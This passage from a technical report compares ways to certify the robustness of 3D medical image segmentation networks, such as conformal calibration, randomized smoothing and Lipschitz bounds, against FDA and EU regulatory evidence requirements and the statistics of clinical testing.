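The guarantees are still weak in the paper's medical test, on polyps in endoscopy images. At ε = 0.1 the certificate allows the network to miss up to 61% of a polyp's pixels on average, and at ε = 0.3 up to 87%. For a colour image of 256×256 pixels, ε = 0.1 covers a uniform shift of only 0.06 grey levels. Massena and colleagues also report that an attacker needs an average ε of at least 0.42 to make the network miss 70% of a polyp. This more reassuring figure is consistent with the others if a few very robust images raise the average. Real attacks may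 do less damage than the certificate allows, because the calculation assumes that an attacker can produce any change of length Lε in the scores by changing the image.

### Choosing among them for a 3D scan

| | Conformal reachability | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network covered | Any network, unmodified | The smoothed version of a network | A network trained with the constraints |
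| Perturbations covered | Nearly all scans drawn from a chosen distribution | Every scan within an L2 radius | Every scan within an L2 radius |
| Role of chance | Coverage and confidence | Confidence in the votes | None |
| Runs per scan in the tests | 12,000 | 60 to 120 for SegCertify | 1 |
| What can still go wrong | An adversarial scan, or faults unlike the sampled ones | Abstention on important voxels, or use of the original network | Low accuracy, or a radius too small to matter |

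Conformal calibration is the most practical of the three for an existing clinical network and a scanner fault with a few unknowns. It needs no retraining, and it tests the software the hospital runs, including preprocessing if the tester applies the fault before preprocessing begins. Only the other two give a worst-case guarantee against an attacker who can alter voxels freely.

None of the experiments described in this section used a 3D medical volume, though other studies may have, and nothing in the mathematics limits the methods to 2D images. At one second per volume, the 12,000 runs for conformal reachability would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Storing the 4,000 outputs needed for the hull, with one 4-byte score per voxel, would take 34 GB at 128×128×128 voxels and 2.1 TB at 512×512×512. The plain box needs only each score's mean, minimum and maximum, so it would be feasible at full resolution,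 as would calibrating the Dice score directly.

Smoothing would need fewer runs, though a clinic would have to repeat them for every patient. A Lipschitz certificate would add almost no time to a normal segmentation, but someone would first have to train a constrained 3D network accurate enough to use. Small organs would be especially hard to certify. A shift of one grey level across a 32×32×32 volume has a length of 0.71, and the certificate has to allow for all the resulting change in the scores falling on the kidney.

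## What medical regulators require as evidence of performance

Medical regulators judge segmentation software mainly by how well it performs on scans from real patients. In the United States, a maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling such software. In the European Union, the maker usually needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Neither system appears to require a formal proof about a neural network, though a proof could add to the evidence that both require.

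### Verification and validation

"Verification" and "validation" have different meanings in device regulation and in computer science. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA warns that "validation" can cause confusion because machine-learning developers often use it for tuning a network on scans held back from training. The FDA advises makers not to use the word in this sense when they apply to sell a device.

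| Field | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Proving that a property holds for every input in a set | Checking that the property is the one people need |
| Machine learning | No settled meaning | Tuning a network, or choosing between networks, on held-back data |
| Device regulation | Confirming with objective evidence that the device meets its written requirements | Confirming with objective evidence that the device consistently meets the needs of its intended use |

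Suppose a manufacturer requires that a brightness shift of up to 2% change a lesion's measured volume by no more than 5%. The manufacturer could verify, in the regulatory sense, that its software meets this limit by testing or, for a given scan, by proof. A robustness proof cannot validate the software, which requires showing that the volumes are accurate enough for a neurologist to follow a patient's disease.

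These duties belong to design controls, the procedures by which a maker sets requirements for a device, checks the design against them and manages later changes. Under the rules the draft cites, a maker must test production units in actual or simulated use. It must also validate, or where appropriate verify, every design change before putting it into effect. A new quality regulation replaced most of those rules on February 2, 2026 and refers instead to the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar.

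The FDA asks makers to state which version of a model they tested and how it differs from the version on sale. A proof offered as evidence would therefore not cover the product if it was about a simplified network or a version that the maker has since retrained. ISO 13485 also requires makers to validate the software they use in their quality system, which would probably include the verifier. The misprinted ReLU constraint described earlier shows how an error in such a tool could produce false proofs.

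### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most radiology software reaches the US market through section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker picks a legally marketed device, called the predicate, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. They may use different technology if the difference raises no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

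According to the FDA draft, an AI-enabled device that meets these conditions can be substantially equivalent to a predicate without AI. Makers of novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

A 510(k) clearance is therefore a relative judgement. The maker proposes criteria suited to the task, and FDA reviewers decide whether the criteria and results are adequate. The FDA has no general Dice threshold that all segmentation devices must meet.

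### How to design the test

The central evidence is usually a standalone performance test. The maker runs the finished software on a set of scans, without letting a clinician correct the output, and compares each mask with the ground truth. The FDA makes recommendations about where the scans come from, who draws the ground truth and when the maker decides what counts as a pass.

The test scans should be independent of those used in development. In general, the FDA wants them to come from different clinical sites and wants the maker to keep them from the developers. A network can learn features peculiar to one scanner or hospital and still score well on other scans from the same place. The draft gives the example of a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas but not in those of harmless moles. If the test images contained the same misleading cue, the test would not expose the problem.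 The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and it asks makers who use foreign data to explain how those patients and their care compare with those in the United States.

Developers may remove incomplete or faulty scans from the training data, but they should process test scans only as the product would in use. If they dropped every test scan with motion blur, the results would overstate how well the software works in a hospital that cannot drop them.

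The FDA calls the ground truth a reference standard and defines it as the best available representation of the patient's true condition. For a segmentation device, clinicians normally draw it. The maker should report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, the instructions they followed, how much they disagreed and how they resolved it. The FDA recommends that each annotator work without knowing what the others have drawn. Disagreement between annotators affects how to interpret a network's score. If two experts' outlines of the same lesions typically score 0.7 on Dice when compared with each other, a network that scores 0.7 against one expert may be doing as well as the other.

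The maker should also set the acceptance criteria in advance. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the draft recommends a statistical analysis plan that fixes how the maker will analyse the results, including those for subgroups. Without a plan, a maker could calculate many measures and report only the best one. If an inadequate network had a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one. The FDA is interested in version history for a similar reason, because a maker who adjusts the model after seeing the test results no longer has an independent test.

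Finally, the maker should break the results down by factors such as age, sex, race, disease severity, clinical site, scanner and imaging protocol. Good results in a large group can hide poor results in a small one, and the FDA may restrict the intended use if the device is unsafe for some patients. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, has said more generally that makers should validate an algorithm in the population it is meant for.

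All of this is advice in a document that the FDA marks as nonbinding and not for implementation. Manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. In fiscal 2026 the FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority lists, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. The document was still a draft that month.

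### How Quantib tested Brain WMH

Quantib, a Dutch company, makes Brain WMH, which finds white matter hyperintensities in brain MRI scans. These patches appear bright on a type of scan called FLAIR and are common in multiple sclerosis and in older people with cognitive impairment. The software labels the patches, measures their volume and assigns them to anatomical regions. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the application on May 19, 2025 and found the device substantially equivalent on September 25.

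The clearance letter for Brain WMH and the company's summary, both published by the FDA (2025), describe the evidence. The predicate, Quantib ND, is an earlier product from the same company that needs two types of MRI scan and lets the user adjust the result by hand. Brain WMH needs only the FLAIR scan and is fully automatic, so a clinician who sees an error can disregard the mask but can't correct it in the software. The summary does not specify whether the network processes the scan as a volume or slice by slice.

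Quantib trained the network on 474 scans and tested the software on 110 others from 90 patients at several sites. Most of the test data came from the United States.

| Part of the test | What Quantib reported |
|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 22 to 90, scanned for multiple sclerosis or cognitive impairment |
| Magnet strength | 32 scans at 1.5 tesla, 78 at 3 tesla |
| Scanner maker | 60 scans from GE, 39 from Philips, 11 from Siemens |
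| Ground truth | Three experts, with a fourth to adjudicate |
| Segmentation | Dice score of 0.58 ± 0.21, higher than the predicate's and within the range of variation between observers |
| Anatomical labels | Within the range of the observers' performance |
| Labels across scans of the same patient | 97.1% correct |
| Repeated scans | Consistent volumes, on a separate test set |
| Acceptance criteria | Fixed in advance and met, but not published |

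High Dice scores are much harder to achieve on small lesions than on large structures, so a score of 0.58 is less poor than it looks beside the 0.943 that TotalSegmentator averages over them. If a lesion is a cube of 3×3×3 voxels and the network draws a cube of the same size one voxel too far to the left, the cubes share 18 of their 27 voxels and the Dice score is 0.67. The same one-voxel error on a cube of 30×30×30 voxels gives 0.97. The comparison with human observers is therefore more informative than the score alone.

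However, scores varied widely around the average. The summary does not specify whether the 0.21 is a standard deviation, but if it is, a scan one standard deviation below the mean would score only 0.37. The published figures also don't show whether the software works equally well on every scanner. For example, hypothetical mean scores of 0.65 on the 60 GE scans, 0.55 on the 39 Philips scans and 0.30 on the 11 Siemens scans would also give an overall mean of 0.58. The FDA may have seen a breakdown that rules this out, because a public summary contains only part of what the maker submits.

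The same applies to the acceptance criteria. The summary shows that Brain WMH met them but not whether the required Dice score was 0.4 or 0.55, and it gives no figures for the predicate or the observers. Future summaries may be more useful, because the FDA draft includes an example public summary with a model card, a short standard description of a model and its performance.

Quantib's test on repeated scans is its closest evidence to a robustness certificate. The company compared pairs of scans taken a short time apart from the same person, whose lesions should hardly have changed. Differences between the two lesion volumes therefore come mostly from noise, positioning and other variation in the scanner or software. These disturbances are real and include slight head movements, which none of the perturbation sets described earlier contains, but each pair of scans shows only one instance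 of such disturbances.

Quantib's summary also describes verification, which consisted of unit tests of individual pieces of the program, integration tests of the pieces working together, and system tests of the complete product. The quality and safety standards it lists cover risk management, the software life cycle and the DICOM format for medical images. The summary doesn't mention any formal proof about the network.

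### Evidence for a measured volume

A device that reports volumes makes a measurement, so its maker has to consider more than mask overlap. In separate guidance, *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions*, the FDA asks makers of functions that derive numbers from medical images to assess how uncertain those numbers are. The draft guidance on AI refers to this document.

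The uncertainty has two parts, bias and imprecision. Bias is a consistent error, such as volumes that are 10% too large on average. Imprecision is the scatter between repeated measurements of the same thing. A manufacturer can estimate imprecision by scanning people twice, as Quantib did, but estimating bias requires scans with known volumes or a good substitute for them.

A clinician following a lesion over time needs to know both the random error and the bias of the volume measurements. If repeated measurements of an unchanged lesion have a standard deviation of 0.5 ml, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 ml. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of such differences lie within 1.4 ml of zero, so a measured growth of 1 ml could easily be random error. A constant bias cancels out when the clinician compares two scans, but not if the scans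 came from machines with different biases.

The guaranteed volume range derived earlier includes no allowance for bias or for disturbances outside the perturbation set, so it cannot replace either figure.

### European rules

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer has to show that the device itself meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements. European law has no general route to market equivalent to the 510(k) comparison. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A notified body has to assess devices in class IIa and above.

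The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, a planned assessment of all the relevant clinical data, and keep it up to date while the device is on the market. The regulation leaves the maker to specify and justify how much clinical evidence the device needs. European guidance for medical software, known as MDCG 2020-1, divides the task into three parts. For software like Brain WMH, they would amount to the following:

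- **Valid clinical association:** the volume of these lesions is related to the patient's condition.
- **Technical performance:** the software measures that volume accurately and reliably from the scans it receives.
- **Clinical performance:** the result is useful for the intended patients when the intended users have it.

A robustness proof would fit under technical performance. It could support a claim that the software is reliable under a stated disturbance, and the regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable. It would not be evidence for the other two parts.

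The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The maker must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, the maker must also protect it against adversarial examples, the kind of altered input that made the networks in the attack experiments fail.

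Article 15 sets no numerical limits, such as the amount of noise a network must tolerate or the number of voxels that may change, and it does not specify which perturbation set a maker should use. A maker could offer tests under attack, a probabilistic guarantee or a sound proof as evidence of robustness, and the notified body would have to judge whether that evidence was enough.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2027, but in 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

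How the Act applies to devices may also change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act's list of product laws. Article 15 would then no longer bind device makers directly, although the Commission could write similar requirements into the device rules. Makers will need to know the outcome of this proposal before planning around the 2028 date.

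### The standard on formal methods

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It explains how to select and apply these methods and manage their use during a network's life. It applies to neural networks in general and sets no pass mark for medical devices, so a manufacturer who follows it still has to choose the perturbation set and the property to verify.

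The standard is voluntary. Under the EU AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only if the Commission has requested the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by ISO or adoption by a European standards body is not enough on its own.

The US FDA keeps a database of the consensus standards it recognises. A manufacturer can shorten part of the evidence it submits by declaring that its device conforms to one of these standards. It can also use a standard outside the database, but must then explain to reviewers why results obtained with it should count.

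### Whether regulators ask for proofs

No medical regulator in the United States or the EU appears to require a formal proof for a neural network. The FDA describes performance validation as evaluating a model's statistical performance, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not name a method. Aviation regulators have discussed the idea more. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using formal methods to check machine-learning systems for aircraft.

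Neither the FDA's nor the EU's approach prevents a maker from submitting a proof, but regulators may not accept it. Brain WMH's public summary cites no proof, and no cleared segmentation device is known to have relied on one. However, the FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, and their public summaries omit much of the evidence, so a maker could have included a proof in a confidential file.

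The 510(k) route gives manufacturers little reason to produce a formal proof. A new device has to be substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. If the predicate was cleared based on a standalone test, another standalone test is the obvious way to show equivalence. A proof would add cost without replacing any of the clinical data.

The FDA recognises that tests can cover only a small part of what a device may encounter. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 paper in which the agency treats testing every conceivable input to a generative device as impractical. The agency suggests evaluating such devices somewhat as medical schools evaluate doctors, with benchmark tests followed by evidence from clinical or clinically representative use. The paper concerns devices that accept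 open-ended input, not segmentation networks, and does not bind the agency. But it shows that the FDA is leaning towards broader sampling rather than proof where exhaustive testing is impractical.

A maker who wants to rely on a certificate can ask the FDA about it before applying, through the agency's Q-Submission programme. The draft recommends early contact when a maker plans to use novel validation methods. The maker would need to bring the written requirement the proof is meant to satisfy, measurements that justify the perturbation set, and evidence that the verifier analysed the same weights and preprocessing that the product uses. It would also need to explain what the undecided cases mean, since a reviewer who is used to pass-or-fail tests may read "unknown" as a failure.

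## Comparing a worst-case certificate with a clinical test

Regulators ask for evidence about patients, whereas a verifier proves a property of the network's output on altered versions of a single scan. Both kinds of evidence can be correct and still have little overlap, so it helps to state exactly what each one establishes.

### The two claims in logical form

A certificate concerns a reference scan x₀ and its perturbation set X(x₀). It has the form

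for every scan x in X(x₀), the mask for x has property P

where P might be a Dice score of at least 0.9 against the reference mask. The claim allows no exceptions, but it covers only one patient's scan.

In a clinical test, the tester draws scans at random from a population of patients and compares the network's masks with the ground truth. The result usually has one of these forms:

with 95% confidence, the population's mean Dice score lies between a and b

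with 95% confidence, at least a share p of the population's scans pass

where "pass" might mean a Dice score of at least 0.8. The 95% describes the method. If many testers repeated the study with fresh scans, about 95% of their claims or more would be true. The claim extends to patients the tester never saw, but it allows exceptions and concerns only the scans as the machine recorded them.

Neither claim implies the other. The network described earlier that labels everything as background would receive every certificate but fail the clinical test, and the attack experiments showed that a network can also pass the clinical test and fail certification.

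A stronger certificate would cover every patient. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) describes global robustness as local robustness at every point of the input space. No useful segmentation network can strictly meet this definition. If one changes a scan with a kidney into a scan without one in many tiny steps, some voxel's label must change at some step, so the network is not strictly robust at the scan just before that step.

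*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) limits the requirement to inputs that people can recognise and the network classifies correctly. According to the paper, even this version is hardly verifiable, because the input space is huge and there is no oracle for identifying recognisable inputs. The paper instead proposes verifying each input when it arrives. The fastest TensorStar runs took 44 minutes, which might be acceptable in radiotherapy planning but not in an emergency department.

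### Failures that each would miss

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner. Confidence intervals from the old test do not account for the change because they measure only the variation between random samples from the same source, as *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot, 2023) points out. The old certificates do not cover the new scanner's images either, unless its image of each patient happens to lie inside the old perturbation set. A change in resolution or contrast would usually put it outside. The hospital can compute new certificates, but they would show only that the masks are stable.

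A small test can easily miss rare anatomy. If one patient in 500 has fused kidneys, a test of 100 scans has an 82% chance of including no such patient. A larger test may include some, but its mean score may not reveal the problem. If the network scores 0.9 on everyone else and 0 on these patients, they lower the mean by only 0.0018. Certificates for other patients don't cover fused kidneys, and a certificate for a patient who has them might only confirm that the network makes the same mistake under every perturbation.

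Errors in the ground truth distort the test but not a certificate of stability. For example, if experts consistently outlined a cubic organ of 10×10×10 voxels one voxel too far out on every side, a perfect mask would score 0.73, while a network that had learned their mistake would score 1. More scans with the same mistake would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

A certificate for brightness shifts does not cover streaks from a metal implant, which lie outside its perturbation set. A clinical test may include such streaks if they are common enough. If they affect 1% of scans, a test of 100 scans has a 63% chance of including at least one scan with streaks.

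The opposite case is a harmful input that lies inside the set but almost never occurs. In Stuart and Duggirala's kidney experiments, a patch of at most 27 voxels changed at least 39 labels on one scan. A clinical test would be very unlikely to include a patch with those intensities in that place, so only an attack or a verifier would find the problem. The problem matters more if someone could tamper with the scan, because a patch that arises only by chance would rarely do harm.

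### The precision of a mean Dice score

For a test set of n scans with mean score μ and standard deviation σ, the 95% confidence interval for the population's mean is approximately

μ ± 1.96 σ / √n

With 100 scans and a standard deviation of 0.08, this is ±0.016, so a measured mean of 0.90 gives an interval from 0.884 to 0.916. Halving the width takes four times as many scans.

The formula treats the sample mean as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. El Jurdi and colleagues checked it against the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test scores with replacement and records how much the means vary. For a 3D network that segments part of the hippocampus, tested on 110 scans, the formula gave ±0.0052 and the bootstrap gave −0.0053 to +0.0051. The two methods also agreed closely on brain tumours, where the scores varied four times as much.

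A standard deviation of 0.08 is optimistic for many tasks. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied 19 models on each of 12 segmentation tasks. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's real scores, drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from it, and checked how often the confidence intervals contained the true mean. The median combination of model and task required about 250 scans for an interval 0.05 wide, while a quarter of the combinations required fewer than 50. The median figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.2, at which 100 scans give ±0.04.

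For example, if the reported 0.21 is a standard deviation, the published figures for Quantib's Brain WMH give a mean Dice score of 0.58 ± 0.04 over 110 test scans. However, these scans came from only 90 patients, and repeated scans of one patient tend to resemble each other. André and colleagues warn that ignoring such dependence generally makes intervals too narrow.

Even a precise mean gives little information about the worst patients. A mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.08 could come from a network that scores 0.907 on 127 of 128 patients and misses the organ completely in the other. Small test sets often contain no such outlier, which makes both the standard deviation and the interval too small. André and colleagues trace most of the unreliable intervals in their segmentation experiments to outliers.

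These intervals are also only approximate. With ten scans, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true mean only 88 to 89% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a provably valid interval for any number of independent scans and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. But with 100 scans that interval is ±0.136, and narrowing it to ±0.016 would take more than 7,000.

### Counting passes instead

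A manufacturer who cares about failures can count them. Suppose all n scans in a random sample pass. By the same reasoning as for conformal calibration, 95% confidence that at least a share p of the population would pass requires

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.95, 59 scans are enough, and 60 scans give 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046. For p = 0.99, the test needs 299 scans. The calculation assumes that the scans are a random, independent sample and that the tester defined a pass beforehand. It doesn't require any assumption about the distribution of Dice scores.

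A single failure raises the number of scans required from 59 to 93 for a 95% pass rate, and from 299 to 473 for 99%. The tester has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding scans after each failure until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the stated confidence.

Results from a small subgroup support only weak claims. Brain WMH's test included 11 scans from Siemens machines. By the same arithmetic, even if all 11 had passed, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence only that at least 76% of such scans would pass. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026), a paper on 2D images, had 31 malignant lesions in its test set. It estimates that a true difference of 0.025 in Dice score would have a 40 to 50% chance of going undetected in this subgroup.

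Estimating a pass rate takes more scans than estimating a mean because each scan contributes only a pass or a fail. André and colleagues found a similar difference between segmentation scores and classification accuracy. An interval 0.1 wide typically took about 50 scans for segmentation and 250 for classification.

### How precise published results are

Most papers on medical segmentation don't report how precise their results are. El Jurdi and colleagues examined 133 papers on 3D segmentation from three journals in 2022. Only 11 gave a confidence interval or the standard error needed to calculate one. The median test set had 25 scans.

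*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a leading meeting on medical image computing. Of these, 54.8% reported no measure of variability, and one reported confidence intervals. A follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), found that only five of the segmentation papers gave a standard deviation on an independent test set.

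Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the missing intervals by using results from an earlier competition to predict the standard deviation from the mean Dice score. They could do this for 77 papers. The median interval for the best method was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's mean lay inside the best method's interval.

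A published Dice score is often uncertain by more than the improvement the paper claims. This does not show that the two methods were equally good, because comparing them scan by scan on the same images can detect a difference too small to see from their separate intervals.

### A degradation test on PET/CT scans

Testers can also deliberately degrade real scans and measure the effect, which is an intermediate option between a clinical test and a certificate. Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model*, did this for head and neck cancer. They trained a 3D U-Net on PET/CT scans from the public HECKTOR dataset, which comes from nine centres, and kept 50 patients for testing. The network outlines the primary tumour and any lymph nodes the cancer has spread to.

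Schanne and colleagues applied six faults to each test patient's images: Gaussian noise, spike noise, a bias field, motion, blur and ghosting. They applied each fault at three levels of severity, to the CT and PET images separately. This gave 36 altered versions per patient, or 1,800 in total.

Blur, ghosting and motion lowered the median Dice score by less than 0.05. Spike noise and bias fields degraded segmentation the most, especially for the lymph nodes, and sometimes made the network miss a tumour entirely. Spike noise tended to reduce accuracy more for larger tumours, although large structures are normally easier to segment.

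Two radiation oncologists then graded a selection of the masks. The table gives the average share they considered usable, with some corrections if necessary.

| Scans | Primary tumour | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 unaltered | 79.7% | 73.4% |
| 18 degraded | 77.8% | 27.9% |

The fall from 73.4% to 27.9% is large but imprecise. The two groups contain different patients, so the faults may not explain all of the difference. The degraded scans were also deliberately chosen as bad cases, and Schanne and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound. Even if the scans had been a random sample, about 5 usable masks out of 18 would give a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 51%.

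The most harmful faults may also be unusual in practice. Bias fields are mainly an MRI fault, as is the spike noise simulated by TorchIO, the software library that Schanne and colleagues used. Neither is typical of PET or CT. A manufacturer would need to know how often comparable distortions occur before using these figures to estimate risk.

Even on the unaltered scans, the network completely missed 4 of the 50 primary tumours and the lymph-node tumours of 5 patients. The abstract gives Dice scores of 0.766 and 0.698, but these are medians. The means, which reflect the complete misses more strongly, are 0.678 and 0.614.

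Formally verifying this experiment would be far beyond any current sound verifier. Each scan had up to 12.4 million voxels in each of its two channels, almost 400 times as many as the volumes in the kidney proofs, and the final mask combined the outputs of five networks. The test handled this scale but covered only 36 points around each patient, so it does not rule out a failure at an intermediate severity or with a bias field of a different shape.

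### Certifying a random sample of scans

A tester can combine the two methods by running a verifier on randomly drawn scans and treating "certified" as the outcome. If 60 out of 60 scans receive a certificate, the earlier calculation gives

with 95% confidence, for at least 95% of the population's scans x₀, every x in X(x₀) has property P

An ordinary test with 60 passes would support a claim about the population's scans alone. The claim based on certificates also covers all the altered versions of each scan in its perturbation set. Up to 5% of patients may still lack this protection.

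The definition of "certified" has to be realistic. Only three of the 38 kidney runs ended with no changed or undecided voxels, all on the same scan with the mildest type of darkening. If the definition allowed a fragility of up to 0.1, 24 of the 38 would count as certified. These runs were not a random sample and their sets excluded the reference scan, so the figures only illustrate how much the number of certified runs depends on the limit.

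Undecided cases, time-outs and crashes must count as failures. A tester who discarded them would probably remove the scans with the most unstable ReLUs and make the network look better than it is. Counting them as failures keeps the claim sound, although the true share of robust scans in the population may be higher. An attack on the same scans gives an upper limit on how many can be certified. If it finds violations on 4 of 60 scans, no verifier can certify more than 56.

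If the sample has ground truth, the tester can also require accuracy. The voxel verdicts give each scan a guaranteed Dice score against the ground truth, and the tester could count a scan as certified only if that score is at least 0.8. A result of 60 out of 60 would then support a claim about accuracy throughout the neighbourhoods, and a network that is consistently wrong would fail. The tester could also average the guaranteed scores and report an ordinary confidence interval, which uses more information than a pass rate.

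Variants of this design already exist for classifiers. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a network passes if random samples show, with high confidence, that its risk of not being robust is below a chosen threshold. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses images from a generative model to estimate how often a classifier is robust. For medical scans, a claim based on generated images would apply to the distribution of scans the model generates rather than to real patients, so real scans are better if enough are available.

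*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) shows why a manufacturer would have to repeat the verification after retraining a network. Le and Cao trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images for each. Accuracy was almost identical across the classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but at one perturbation size the share of images certified averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

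The choice of images cannot explain this spread because every classifier was tested on the same ones. Some of it may come from the five-minute limit on each proof, since a property that is true but slow to prove counts against the classifier. Le and Cao recommend reporting confidence intervals for certified shares and using larger, more varied sets of unseen data.

### What the combined test would cost

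The kidney experiments give a rough idea of the price. The table assumes one machine and one perturbation set per scan.

| Time per scan | 60 scans | 299 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 44 minutes (shortest run) | 44 hours | 9 days |
| 13.8 hours (average finished run) | 35 days | 172 days |
| 159 hours (longest finished run) | about 400 days | 5.4 years |

The runs are independent, so 60 machines could complete the first set within a week even if every run took the longest time. But all these times are for the simplified kidney network, and seven of the 38 runs did not finish. A manufacturer covering three faults would need three proofs per scan. It could use the same 60 patients for all three faults, but it should count a patient as certified against all of them only if all three proofs succeed.

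Replacing each sound proof with a conformal guarantee would make it feasible to check a full-size network. At one second per run, testing 6,905 altered versions of each of 60 scans would take 115 hours. The guarantee would cover nearly all of each scan's neighbourhood, as measured by the chosen distribution, instead of all of it.

### Certificates or more test data

A manufacturer's risk file lists the ways a device could cause harm and the measures that reduce each risk. One entry might be that a drifting scanner darkens the image by up to 2%, causing the software to underestimate a lesion's volume. Certificates on a random sample of scans address this risk directly, while an ordinary test set may contain hardly any scans with that much drift. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) argues more broadly that models of a classifier's reliability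 are unconvincing without evidence about its robustness. It combines that evidence with the operational profile, a description of the inputs the system will receive in use. The same group had earlier proposed a safety case based on both robustness verification and operational testing.

For a fault with one unknown, such as darkening, dense testing is a convincing alternative to proof. The manufacturer could darken each of 60 scans to 1,000 different levels and run the real network on all of them. At one second per run, this would take 17 hours, less than the fastest possible set of TensorStar proofs, and it would work at full resolution. The tests would miss a failure only if it occurred in a very narrow range between two neighbouring levels. No grid of tests can cover independent changes to thousands of voxels, but sound proofs for such changes are not available at clinical resolution either.

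One argument for spending the money on test data is that hospitals are most likely to meet failures caused by new scanners, different patients and unusual anatomy, which are outside every perturbation set described so far. Stuart and Duggirala themselves cite a pneumonia detector that may perform much worse on X-rays from another hospital. Test sets also have plenty of room to grow, with medians of 25 scans in the journals and 62 at MICCAI. Fifty annotated scans from a new hospital could expose a serious drop in accuracy that certificates for the old hospital's scans would not reveal, however many were computed.

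The best reply is that certification and clinical testing don't always compete for the same resources. Annotating 60 more scans would take a clinician 180 hours, at the three hours per patient quoted earlier for manual contouring. Certifying stability takes computer time but doesn't need ground truth, so a manufacturer could do it on unannotated scans from many hospitals. Testing more patients would also leave the worst case around each scan unexamined, because each scan contains only one sample of the scanner's noise.

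At present, this reply helps only manufacturers whose network is small enough to verify. A manufacturer with a full-size 3D network tested at a single hospital should first obtain annotated scans from a second hospital and run a degradation test based on measured scanner faults. If it has done both and its risk file still contains a fault with few unknowns, it has a better reason to pay for proofs.
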